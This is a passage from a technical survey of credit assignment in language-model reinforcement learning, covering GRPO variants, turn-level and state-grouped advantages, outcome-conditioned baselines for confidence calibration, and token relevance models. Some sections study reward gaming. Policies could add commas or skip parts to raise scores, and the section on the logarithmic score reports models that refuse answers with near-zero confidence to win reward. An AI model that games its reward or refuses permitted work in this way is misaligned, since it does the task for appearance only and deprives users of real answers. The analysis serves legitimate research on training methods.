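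FACES used 2.45 times as many GPU hours as FIRES over 100 training steps. The two runs used different reward models, which probably explains most of the difference, since masks need almost no computation.

### One advantage with different weights

A method can also treat spans differently without giving them separate advantages. Kulkarni and Fazli (2026), in *Video-FLAIR*, trained vision-language models to choose among three styles of reasoning about images and videos. They use GDPO to combine seven rewards into one advantage per response and multiply it by a token weight c_t:

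$$A_t=A_{\text{sum}}\,c_t,\qquad c_t\ge 0,\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t=1$$

Tokens that state evidence, such as a timestamp or the position of an object, get high weights. Filler, repetitions of the question, and hedges such as "maybe" get low weights.

As in S2T-RLHF, the weights are never negative, so they could not reinforce response 4's honest confidence while discouraging its wrong solution. When a response has a negative advantage, the weights can also penalize accurate evidence more than the filler around it.

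In an ablation on three benchmarks, removing the token weights lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 54.2% on MMMU, from 27.3% to 26.0% on EMMA, and from 56.9% to 55.8% on Video-MMMU. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model had scored 25.8% on EMMA, which tests reasoning that needs both images and text, so most of the small gain on that benchmark disappeared without the weights.

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) found that the relative weight of two parts of the output determined whether training worked in one case. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model begins each response with one token that selects short or long reasoning. A correct short response earns 1, a correct long one earns slightly less, and a wrong one earns −1. There is only one reward, and the token and the rest of the response get the same advantage.

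GRPO averages over response length, so the token that chooses the reasoning mode gets a weight of 1/501 when 500 tokens follow it but only 1/5,001 when 5,000 do. As a result, the policy soon stopped choosing long reasoning. Fang and colleagues report that within 120 training steps, fewer than ten of the 1,024 responses sampled at each step were long.

They attribute the collapse to the smaller updates from long responses. The effect probably comes from differences between questions. The advantages within a group add up to zero, so if all responses in a mode had the same length, the update would still favour the mode that did better on that question. But hard questions, where long reasoning helps most, also tend to need longer responses, so they would count for less in the batch.

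Their remedy gives the mode token a fixed weight α and averages the other tokens separately:

$$\alpha L_0+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t$$

L_t is the clipped GRPO term for token t, and L_0 is the term for the mode token. Fang and colleagues set α to 0.001. With α at 0.5, the policy settled on a mode for each question before training had improved its short answers. With α at 0.001, use of long reasoning first rose and then fell as short answers became more accurate.

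| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Long reasoning after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 | 52% |
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 | 13% |

*Before* refers to the original reasoning model, which always reasoned at length. Some of the drop in accuracy on MATH-500 may come from the fine-tuning that trained the model to use two modes.

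The drift can also go the other way. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO moved a model towards long reasoning. Dividing by the standard deviation gave rare successes more weight, and those successes looked more like long reasoning. Thinkless omits this division.

Length averaging matters for masked rewards as well. If a 10-token confidence report follows a 990-token solution, the report makes up 1% of the tokens in the update, however accurate its advantage is. Averaging over each part separately avoids this, but the developer has to choose how much weight to give each part.

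### Turns as parts

The output of an agent that uses tools has natural boundaries. The agent writes a search query, waits for the results and continues, so the software can detect where each turn ends. A query can receive a reward as soon as its results arrive, while the reward for the final answer comes later.

The search reward should not apply to the final answer, because nothing in the answer can change it. But the final reward should reach the query, since a good query makes a correct answer more likely. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, build both rules into a turn-level version of GRPO. For turn k of K, the advantage is

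$$A_{(k)}=\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{\,l-k}A_l^{\text{turn}}+\alpha^{\,K-k}A^{\text{final}}$$

Each turn gets the advantage from its own reward plus the advantages from later turns and the final answer. A discount α, between 0 and 1, shrinks an advantage each time it passes back one turn.

Suppose a query finds good results, for an advantage of +1, but the final answer is wrong, for an advantage of −1. The query's total advantage is then 1 − α. It is 0 when α is 1, +0.5 when α is 0.5, and +1 when α is 0, because the final answer then has no effect on it. In a 20-turn conversation with α at 0.9, the first turn gets 14% of the final turn's advantage. A low α reduces noise from later turns but gives an early turn too little credit or blame for its real effects on them, the same bias that comes from cutting influential tokens off from a reward.

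Wei and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that searched Wikipedia once and then answered a trivia question:

| Training | Search reward (maximum 0.5) | Exactly correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final reward only | 0 | 0% |
| All rewards merged | 0.372 | 33.5% |
| Turn-level advantages | 0.393 | 50.1% |

The model trained only on the final reward ended up with no successful searches. The other two models found the answer in their search results almost equally often, so most of the difference between them comes from how well they used the results. This fits the idea that the search reward had been adding noise to the answer tokens.

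The number of rollouts this method needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. To compare actions at a given turn fairly, it samples several actions from the same history, then several more after each of those. With groups of eight, a four-turn conversation needs 8³, or 512, rollouts per question. Every rollout must also have the same number of turns.

For conversations of up to four turns, Wei and colleagues therefore used PPO, with another model judging each turn. In this setup, later results could still affect how earlier turns were trained. Turn rewards raised the share of correct answers across seven question-answering datasets from 43.2% to 44.7%, a much smaller gain than in the two-turn experiment. When Wei and colleagues instead treated each turn as a separate, complete training example, the share was 33.5% with the final reward and 29.3% with turn rewards. With turn rewards,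 the model often scored well on its turns and then answered wrongly.

### Comparing actions from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, found a way to compare individual actions without extra rollouts. Their method, GiGPO, uses the fact that agents working on the same task often return to the same place, such as a page of search results in an online shop. It collects every action taken from that place across the group and compares what followed. The advantage of an action is

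$$A=A^{\text{episode}}+\omega A^{\text{step}}$$

The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. The second compares the action with others taken from the same state, using the later rewards, discounted for each step of delay. Feng and colleagues set ω to 1.

Suppose that one agent clicks the wrong product, goes back, and then clicks the right one, which completes the task. Another agent starts from the same results page, clicks through to the next page and fails. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the three choices made on that page compare as follows:

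| Action | Discounted reward | Minus the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right product | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| Wrong product, corrected later | 0.81 | +0.21 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is sensible, but the wrong click still has a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. Without the discount, the right and wrong clicks would have the same advantage.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps and on online shopping. The success rates are averages over three runs, with eight attempts per group:

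| Model | Task | GRPO | GiGPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | Household | 72.8 ± 3.6% | 86.7 ± 1.7% |
| 1.5B | Shopping | 56.8 ± 3.8% | 65.0 ± 3.2% |
| 7B | Household | 77.6 ± 5.2% | 90.8 ± 1.3% |
| 7B | Shopping | 66.1 ± 3.7% | 72.8 ± 3.2% |

These gains are large relative to the variation between runs, and removing either term from the advantage lowered the success rate. The extra calculations added about half a second to training steps of roughly six minutes. If no state repeats, the second term is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. In the household tasks, more than 65% of states occurred more than once, but exact matches would be rarer on the open web, where pages change constantly.

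*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats everything an agent does between two user messages as one part, which may include several tool calls. It gives each part credit based on the user's next reaction and adds that credit to the advantage from the final outcome. When every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, the outcome advantage is zero, but the local credit can still provide a signal.

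### Output that the software can't divide

Masks depend on the policy writing the markers correctly. When a response has an invalid format, FACES gives all its tokens an advantage of zero. This avoids crediting the wrong span, but it also leaves the malformed response unpenalized. Ren, Wang and colleagues therefore teach the format first, through fine-tuning and a warm-up stage that rewards only format and reply quality. Without such preparation, the rule could discard nearly all responses, since an untrained model may rarely get the format right.

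EchoChat instead falls back on one advantage for the whole response, computed from the total reward. The format reward has a weight of only 0.1 in that total, so a malformed response with good content can still get a positive advantage. A third option is to apply the format reward to every token and mask only the other rewards. A malformed response would then get a format penalty even if the software could not find its parts.

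Omissions are harder to penalise. If the policy leaves out its image description, there are no description tokens to receive the low score. In FACES, the omission can still lower the total reward and so reduce positive credit elsewhere in the response. With a pure mask it has no such effect, so the policy could learn to skip any part on which it usually scores badly. A reward for including every part, applied to the whole response, would restore the penalty.

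Some rewards, such as those for completeness or total length, describe the whole response. Their masks should be 1 everywhere, which brings back the noise of a shared reward, but only for those criteria. GiGPO treats an agent's final success the same way.

### Boundaries the policy can move

The policy's output also determines where the boundaries fall, so training may shift them. Wu, Hu and colleagues split sentences at commas and semicolons and gave +1 for each sub-sentence without a relevance problem. A policy could raise its total reward by writing more commas, though they do not report that this happened. They chose sub-sentences because annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a given sub-sentence contained one.

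The policy can also move text between parts. If a reward penalises long reasoning inside one pair of tags, the policy may continue reasoning inside another. When a stage appears twice in a FACES response, the software keeps only the last non-empty copy, so it doesn't score any earlier draft.

Agents choose how many turns to take, which can change the baseline, even though they can't alter the point at which a tool returns its results. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a method that copies the final reward to every turn before normalising, so attempts with more turns count for more in the mean. This method shares the name MT-GRPO with Wei and colleagues' method, but gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another fails in eight, the mean reward is 0.2, instead of the 0.5 it would be if each attempt counted once. After normalisation,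 the success gets +2 and the failure −0.5. If the turn counts were swapped, the success would get +0.5 and the failure −2.

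## What should the reward for a later block be compared with?

A mask determines which tokens a reward applies to, but the reward still needs a baseline. The group mean is a natural choice for the first block, because every response in the group starts from the same prompt. By the second block, each response continues a different text. In the example of four maths solutions with confidence reports, two of the reports follow correct solutions and two follow wrong ones.

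With the group mean as the baseline, response 2's report gets an advantage of +0.02 even though it gave a right solution a confidence of only 0.5. Its calibration reward of −0.25 is slightly above the mean of −0.27, which is that low mainly because response 3 was confident in a wrong solution. Response 1 also had a right solution, and its report scored −0.01, much better than response 2's.

### Why the group mean is a noisy baseline

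A fairer baseline is V(s), the average reward the policy would get if it wrote the confidence block many times after the same solution s. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, GRPO's group mean estimates the value of the prompt, not the value of the text that a later step continues. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the resulting advantage into its sources. For a confidence report, whose reward r is known as soon as the block ends, there are two:

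$$r-\mu=\big(r-V(s)\big)+\big(V(s)-\mu\big)$$

Here μ is the mean reward for the prompt. The first bracket measures how good the report was, given the solution before it. The second measures how easy the solution made it to earn the reward. If reports after right solutions average −0.13, response 2's +0.02 is the sum of −0.12 for the report and +0.14 for the solution.

The second bracket, which Li, Cao and colleagues describe as a bias, does bias the estimate of a single advantage. But its effect on the plain policy gradient averages to zero, because it doesn't depend on the confidence the policy writes afterwards. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *ProCredit* to defend a shared mean for agents' turns with different histories. A group mean also includes the response's own reward, but this only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G.

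The noise can still be large. Suppose 80% of solutions are right and the policy reports about 0.8 after all of them. The reward for the report is −0.04 after a right solution and −0.64 after a wrong one, with a mean of −0.16. Subtracting the group mean gives the same report an advantage of +0.12 after a right solution and −0.48 after a wrong one. If the policy reports 0.7 after a wrong solution, the advantage is still −0.33, even though 0.7 is better than its usual 0.8.

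One remedy is to sample several continuations of the same text and compare them. VinePPO estimates values this way, and Li, Cao and colleagues do it for each turn of an agent's work, starting with the last. Pavlenko and colleagues think the extra sampling takes too much computation for long outputs, so their method uses only the responses already in the group.

### Blockwise Advantage Estimation

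The method, Blockwise Advantage Estimation, gives each block its own advantage and averages the clipped GRPO terms within each block:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|T_{i,k}|}\sum_{t\in T_{i,k}}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_{i,k},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_{i,k}\big)\right]$$

T_{i,k} is the set of tokens in block k of response i, and A_{i,k} is the advantage of that block. The averaging gives a short confidence report the same total weight as a long solution. Pavlenko and colleagues keep the weights equal so that they don't have another setting to tune. In their experiments, the confidence block also includes a written analysis of what might be wrong with the solution, which makes the two blocks closer in length.

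The solution's advantage is its correctness minus the group mean. For the confidence block, Pavlenko and colleagues compare four baselines:

- **No baseline.** The advantage is the reward itself. Since the calibration reward is never above zero, the update discourages every imperfect report, including good ones.
- **Batch mean.** The baseline is the average reward over all prompts in the batch, so it ignores how hard each prompt is.
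- **Group mean.** The baseline is the average over responses to the same prompt.
- **Outcome-conditioned baseline.** The baseline is the average over responses to the same prompt whose solutions had the same outcome. Reports after right solutions are one subgroup, and reports after wrong solutions are the other.

In the four-response example, subtracting only the mean, the last two give:

| Response | Solution tokens | Confidence tokens, group mean | Confidence tokens, outcome-conditioned |
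| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: right, confidence 0.9 | +0.50 | +0.26 | +0.12 |
| 2: right, confidence 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| 3: wrong, confidence 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.54 | −0.40 |
| 4: wrong, confidence 0.1 | −0.50 | +0.26 | +0.40 |

Only the outcome-conditioned baseline discourages response 2's underconfident report.

Higher confidence always does better after a right solution, and lower confidence always does better after a wrong one. The policy writes its confidence without seeing the verifier's result, so where right and wrong solutions look alike, the two cases push the confidence in opposite directions. With equally reliable baselines, these pushes balance when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right, so the policy does not learn to claim certainty regardless of that chance.

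### When is the outcome enough?

Pavlenko and colleagues give a condition under which the outcome-conditioned baseline estimates V(s) without bias. The outcome o must capture everything in the earlier text that affects the expected reward of the block:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_k\mid x,X_{<k}]=\mathbb{E}[r_k\mid x,o]$$

Here x is the prompt and X_{<k} is the text of all earlier blocks. For confidence reports, the condition holds if the policy tends to report the same numbers after every right solution, and likewise after every wrong one. A well-trained policy shouldn't quite do this, because it should report less confidence in a lucky guess than in a solution it has checked. The baseline is then too high for some reports and too low for others. Like the error of the group mean, this adds noise without changing the average direction of the update.

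That argument requires the outcome to be fixed before the block begins. *Stratified GRPO* (2025) applies a similar idea to search agents with a single reward, by comparing responses with the same search structure. Its average score across seven question-answering benchmarks was up to 11.3 points higher than GRPO's. But the policy decides how often to search during the response, so comparing only responses with the same number of searches gives it no credit for choosing a better number. Pavlenko and colleagues note that Stratified GRPO can also mix in a comparison with the whole group, which would restore some of that credit.

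### When one outcome is rare

If only one of 32 solutions is wrong, its confidence report is the only member of its subgroup. The baseline then equals that report's own reward, so its advantage is zero however overconfident it was. With two wrong solutions, the baseline is the average of the two reports' rewards, so each report is still compared partly with itself.

Including a response's own reward in the baseline multiplies the average update by (n − 1)/n, where n is the size of the response's subgroup. With the group mean, this factor is the same for every response. With the outcome-conditioned baseline, it is smaller for the rarer outcome, which shifts the balance between the upward and downward pushes on confidence. Suppose each solution has a 90% chance of being right and the policy can't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. In groups of 32, the pushes then balance at a confidence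 of about 0.93 instead of 0.90. On hard prompts, the shift is towards underconfidence.

Leaving each response out of its own baseline would nearly remove this shift, bringing the 0.93 back to about 0.90. Only subgroups with a single member would still get no signal. Pavlenko and colleagues suggest using larger groups or moving a small subgroup's mean towards the whole group's mean.

Pavlenko and colleagues tested larger groups with a 7-billion-parameter base model. Going from 32 to 64 responses per prompt reduced the calibration error on GSM8K from 0.04 to 0.02 and changed it little on two other tests. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.7% to 88.4%. The total number of responses per training step stayed the same, so the model trained on half as many different problems, which they believe explains the lower accuracy.

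A subgroup also gives no signal if all its reports contain the same number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training teaches the policy only about the confidence values it samples. This matters in practice because Damani and colleagues found that almost all the reports from a model trained on correctness alone were between 0.9 and 1. Pavlenko and colleagues adjust an entropy bonus during training to keep the policy's output varied, which should make identical reports less common.

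### A check against resampled confidence blocks

To measure how close each baseline comes to V(s), Pavlenko and colleagues used a well-calibrated 7-billion-parameter model and 100 problems from MATH500. For each solution prefix, they sampled 32 new confidence blocks and averaged their rewards. They then compared the advantages based on these averages with those from the baselines that need less compute.

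The outcome-conditioned baseline had the smallest error after both correct and incorrect solutions, and its estimates showed no systematic bias. The batch mean gave biased estimates. This supports the idea that a solution's correctness provides most of the information needed to predict its calibration reward. However, the test used a policy that had already learned calibration, so the baseline may be less accurate early in training.

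Pavlenko and colleagues did not train a model with the resampled baseline. Doing so might be practical for a confidence block, since the new text is usually much shorter than another solution. Comparing the results would show how much worse training is with the estimate that needs less compute.

### Results against RLCR

The main competing method is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), by Damani and colleagues. It adds the correctness and calibration rewards from the example and applies the total to the whole response. The model writes its reasoning, answer, uncertainty analysis and confidence, each in its own tags.

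RLCR sets a high standard. Damani and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, where calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7% and 72.9%. The written analysis contributes to the calibration. When the model trained on HotpotQA had to skip it, calibration error on that dataset rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

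Pavlenko and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 25,000 maths problems, with 32 responses per group.

| Model and test | Accuracy: RLCR | Outcome-conditioned | Group mean | Calibration error: RLCR | Outcome-conditioned | Group mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B Instruct, MATH500 | 68.7% | 67.9% | 66.4% | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.069 |
| 7B Base, MATH500 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 72.7% | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
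| 7B Base, GSM8K | 88.9% | 89.7% | 87.8% | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| 7B Base, AIME 2023–25 | 9.4% | 9.5% | 8.2% | 0.092 | 0.126 | 0.094 |
| 7B Instruct, MATH500 | 78.6% | 77.3% | 76.6% | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| 7B Instruct, GSM8K | 89.8% | 89.1% | 82.4% | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.125 |
| 7B Instruct, AIME 2023–25 | 11.9% | 12.9% | 12.1% | 0.132 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, the outcome-conditioned baseline had half the calibration error of RLCR, a difference of about three standard errors. The difference in accuracy was smaller than its standard error. On the 7-billion-parameter models, the two methods performed about equally well. These standard errors reflect sampling at test time, not variation between training runs, so even the result for the smaller model needs repeating.

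The group mean gave lower calibration error than the outcome-conditioned baseline in five of the seven comparisons, but lower accuracy in all seven. It did badly with the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model on GSM8K, where calibration error was 0.125 and accuracy was almost seven points lower than with the outcome-conditioned baseline. The lower accuracy across all seven comparisons is stronger evidence against the group mean than this single result. Both versions calculate the solution's advantage in the same way, so the difference in accuracy must come from run-to-run variation or from noisy confidence updates disturbing the parameters that the two blocks share.

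Pavlenko and colleagues tried the other two baselines only on the 3-billion-parameter model. Both gave about 66% accuracy, but calibration error was 0.078 with the batch mean and 0.099 with no baseline.

They also tested whether the confidence reports helped choose among several sampled answers. When each answer's vote was weighted by its stated confidence, models trained with the outcome-conditioned baseline performed about as well as those trained with RLCR. The 7-billion-parameter base model trained with the group mean did worse on MATH500 despite its lower calibration error, because fewer of its solutions were right.

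Separate advantages may help more on hard problems, but results on AIME don't show a clear benefit. Under RLCR, a response with stated confidence q gets a total reward of 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. The difference is 2q, so a right solution earns 1.8 more than a wrong one at a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.2 more at 0.1. A policy that states its confidence honestly therefore gets a weak push towards correctness on the problems it finds hardest. With separate advantages, the difference is always 1. On AIME, the outcome-conditioned baseline scored only 0.1 and 1.0 points higher than RLCR, with standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9 for each score.

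### Other evidence on separate confidence advantages

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain from separation. They trained Qwen3-8B with separate advantages for solutions and confidence reports, using the group mean as the baseline for both. Across five maths benchmarks, accuracy averaged 60.8% and calibration error 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR, and 57.3% and 0.258 for their method without separation.

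Ma, Wen and colleagues' choice of target may have made the group mean a fairer comparison. They compare each report with a mixture of its own solution's correctness and the group's success rate, whereas Pavlenko and colleagues compare it with the solution's correctness alone. Because the success rate is the same for the whole group, the mixture makes the reward depend less on whether a particular solution was right. Using only the success rate would give every solution in the group the same target, but it raised calibration error to 0.209.

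The size of the accuracy gain is less certain. Plain GRPO scored 60.4% when Ma, Wen and colleagues read the model's confidence from token probabilities, and 57.4% when the model had to state its confidence. Changing the output's form can evidently move accuracy by about as much as the separation did.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also normalises the confidence reward over the whole group. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the baseline problem by having the model state its confidence first. All confidence blocks in a group then follow the same prompt, so the group mean is a fair comparison. But the stated confidence can reflect only how difficult the question is for the model, not the quality of the solution it goes on to write.

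Damani and colleagues found a case where a mask gave worse calibration than RLCR. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied a calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The starting model was highly overconfident, which may have left it with few useful confidence values to learn from. Damani and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and also that learning accuracy and calibration together may help both. The two methods started from different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mask.

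For agents, a more specific baseline can even do worse. Ma, Zhu and colleagues trained models to complete tasks across several apps and compared two baselines for the reward still to come at each turn. One was the mean over all turns for the same task, and the other was the mean over turns that had passed the same checks so far. Task completion was higher with the shared mean at all three model sizes:

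| Model | Mean over all turns | Mean over turns with the same progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 71.5 ± 0.5% | 64.7 ± 5.1% |
| 9B | 78.2 ± 2.6% | 75.3 ± 2.0% |
| 35B | 78.7 ± 0.9% | 74.4 ± 5.2% |

Two agents that have passed the same checks may still face different decisions, because the checks don't record everything in the apps or what the agent has just done. The subgroups were also small, with a median of 6.6 turns, so their means were noisy. Correctness probably predicts the reward for a confidence report better than passed checks predict an agent's future success.

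### Why a logarithmic score led to refusals

RLCR's summed reward depends on the Brier score. Another common way to score confidence is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, which is log q for a right solution and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Used alone, it also rewards honest confidence. Added to correctness, it can reward failure:

| Stated confidence | Right, Brier sum | Wrong, Brier sum | Right, logarithmic sum | Wrong, logarithmic sum |
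| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.89 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.31 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 | −1.30 | −0.11 |

With the Brier score, a right solution always gets a higher total reward than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. With the logarithmic score, the wrong solution gets the higher total when the confidence is below 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, so GRPO reinforces wrong solutions over right ones. If this makes the policy less accurate, training also favours even lower stated confidence, which strengthens the push towards wrong solutions.

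An honest attempt has a higher expected total than a refusal with zero confidence only if its chance of success is above about 65%. Giving correctness more weight makes the problem rarer but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit. With a weight of 5, for example, a wrong solution gets a higher total than a right one when the stated confidence is below 0.7%.

Pavlenko and colleagues report that GRPO with this sum often ended in refusals. In their example, the model calls an algebra problem unfamiliar, answers that it can't determine the result and reports a confidence of 0.001. They don't say what share of runs failed.

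Damani and colleagues produced the same failure in a task designed to provoke it. A 7-billion-parameter model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it did so on nearly every question and had 0% accuracy and perfect calibration. When trained with the Brier score, it made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, a model trained with the logarithmic score kept an accuracy of 59.5%, so the faulty incentive doesn't always cause this failure.

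Separate advantages stop the confidence reward from reinforcing refusals in the solution block. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so its tokens get a negative advantage whenever another response in the group is right. The confidence reward still favours a reported confidence near zero after a refusal.

Pavlenko and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter base model this way and saw no such refusals. After 512 steps, accuracy on MATH500 was 69.7% with the logarithmic score and 75.1% with the Brier score. After 1,024 steps with the logarithmic score, accuracy was 76.7% and calibration error was 0.03. This shows that the logarithmic score can work, but not that it is better, because they don't give a result for the Brier score after 1,024 steps.

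### Two attempts at the same problem

The method also applies when both blocks are solutions. Pavlenko and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve a maths problem, reflect on its work and give a second answer. The first answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right. The second gets 1 if it is right, 0.1 if it is wrong but differs from the first, and 0 if it repeats a wrong answer.

Suppose that four of eight first attempts are right and the policy repeats those answers in its second attempts. Of the four wrong answers, it corrects one, changes two to new wrong answers and repeats one. The mean reward for second attempts is 0.65. If this group mean is the baseline, repeating a right answer and correcting a wrong one both get an advantage of +0.35. With the outcome-conditioned baseline, the correction gets +0.70 and the repeated right answers get 0, because all the responses that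 began with a right answer received the same reward.

On MATH500, the trained model's second attempts were more accurate than its first, whether it sampled one response or several. Pavlenko and colleagues do not compare this improvement with that of the model before training, or of models trained on summed rewards or with the group mean as the baseline. The improvement could therefore come from having a second try at the problem, whatever baseline the training used.

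## Can a trained model mark the tokens responsible for each requirement?

A prompt can contain many requirements without any tags to show where the response meets them. A user might ask for a short story that addresses the reader as "you", ends with a question and never uses the word "ride". Developers call a list of separately checked requirements a rubric. A program or judging model can check each requirement, but each result applies to the whole response.

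Rubrics to Tokens (RTT), a method from April 2026, trains a second language model, called the relevance model, to estimate the probability that each token in a response is relevant to a given requirement. The verifier still decides whether the response met the requirement.

Models that score single tokens existed before RTT. *TLCR* (2024) trained one on general preferences. It labeled tokens as better or worse by having an external language model revise responses and comparing the revisions with the originals. RTT needs a separate set of labels for each requirement.

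### Making the labels

The RTT team started with about 39,600 examples from two public collections of instructions and used two methods to produce responses that broke a requirement. GPT-5.2 rewrote some responses with the smallest edit that would violate one requirement, which is useful because the two versions differ in little except the violation. For other prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote a response after one requirement was removed from the prompt. The final training set had 62,714 samples.

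An annotating language model sorted the requirements into types and, where it could, copied out the exact words that met or broke them. Software matched these words to tokens and labelled them 1, with 0 for the rest. The annotation rules were:

| Requirement | If met | If broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies to the whole response, such as tone or length | Every token is relevant | Every token is relevant |
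| Asks for something specific | The words that provide it | No token is relevant |
| Forbids something specific | No token is relevant | The offending words |

The rules single out particular words in only two of the six cases. If a response should be in capitals but switches to lower case halfway through, they mark all of it, including the part in capitals. If a required phrase is missing, they mark nothing, so the penalty for the omission has to come from somewhere else.

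The team trained relevance models from base models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. Each takes one requirement and the response as input, but not the original prompt.

### Adding two advantages

RTT turns relevance into a reward for each token. For response i, token t and requirement k, the reward is

$$r_{i,t,k}=s_{i,k}\,p_{i,t,k}$$

where p is the relevance and s is the verifier's score for the requirement. RTT's published examples describe offending words as receiving negative rewards, which this formula allows only if s is negative for a violation. The calculations below use +1 for a requirement that the response met and −1 for one that it broke.

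After normalising these rewards and averaging them over the requirements, the method adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the response:

$$A_{i,t}=\alpha\,A_i^{\text{response}}+\beta\,A_{i,t}^{\text{token}},\qquad \alpha=1,\quad \beta=0.5$$

The response-level advantage comes from one of two rewards. One is all-or-nothing, equal to 1 only if the response meets every requirement, and the other is the share of requirements met.

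The token term matters most when the all-or-nothing reward is rare. If a prompt has ten requirements and the policy meets each one 80% of the time, independently, only 11% of responses meet all ten, and about 40% of groups of eight contain no such response. Those groups give GRPO no training signal, but RTT can still reinforce the tokens that met individual requirements.

### What should the token rewards be normalised over?

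RTT's rewards vary by response, token and requirement, so they can be normalised over more than one set. The RTT team tested two options, both of which handle each requirement separately. One normalises over all tokens of all responses in the group, and the other over the tokens of a single response.

In the first option, a longer response has more influence on the mean and standard deviation because it contributes more tokens. Suppose a 100-token response and a 900-token response each meet a requirement with one 20-token sentence. Relevance is 1 for the tokens in that sentence and 0 for all others.

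| Normalised over | Response | Relevant tokens | Other tokens | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both responses | 100 tokens | +4.90 | −0.20 | +0.82 |
| Both responses | 900 tokens | +4.90 | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| Each response alone | 100 tokens | +2.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Each response alone | 900 tokens | +6.63 | −0.15 | 0 |

When the two responses share a mean, the short one gets a positive average and the long one a negative average, although both met the requirement. The RTT team argue that this option suppresses the signal from short responses. In this example it favours the short response, because relevant words make up a larger share of it. Length affects the result in both cases.

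Normalising within each response sets both averages to zero, but length still has an effect, because the same sentence now gets more than three times the advantage in the longer response.

It also removes any comparison between responses, so only the response-level term reflects whether one response did better than another. Unlike GDPO's advantages, RTT's token term reinforces the words that meet a requirement even when every response in the group meets it.

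In the team's ablation, normalising within each response scored higher in 20 of 21 comparisons across three models, by 0.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

### Innocent tokens

Because the token term averages to zero within a response, raising some tokens means lowering others. If a satisfied requirement has relevance 1 on a tenth of the tokens and 0 on the rest, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The relevant tokens get +3 and all the others get −0.33, although they did nothing wrong. With RTT's weights and this one requirement, the total advantages are:

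| Response-level advantage | Relevant tokens | Other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +2.50 | +0.83 |
| 0 | +1.50 | −0.17 |
| −1 | +0.50 | −1.17 |

The update lowers the probability of tokens that aren't at fault unless the response-level advantage is above about +0.17. In the last row, RTT reinforces the right words in a poor response, unlike methods that only scale a single advantage.

With several requirements, the side effects can cancel. Suppose a response meets ten requirements, each in a different tenth of the text. Every token gets +3 from one requirement and −0.33 from each of the other nine, for a total of zero. If the response breaks one requirement, the tokens responsible average −0.60 across the ten requirements, and all other tokens average +0.07. The token term then works as intended, but real requirements rarely divide a response so evenly.

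### When relevance hardly varies

In the other four cases in the annotation table, relevance should be the same for every token. A story that never uses the forbidden word "ride" has no words to credit for the omission, and RTT's relevance model gives every token in the story a value near zero. Normalising within the response magnifies the small differences that remain. If relevance averages 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.001, a token at 0.004 gets a normalised value of +2, even though its original score means it is almost certainly unrelated to the requirement.

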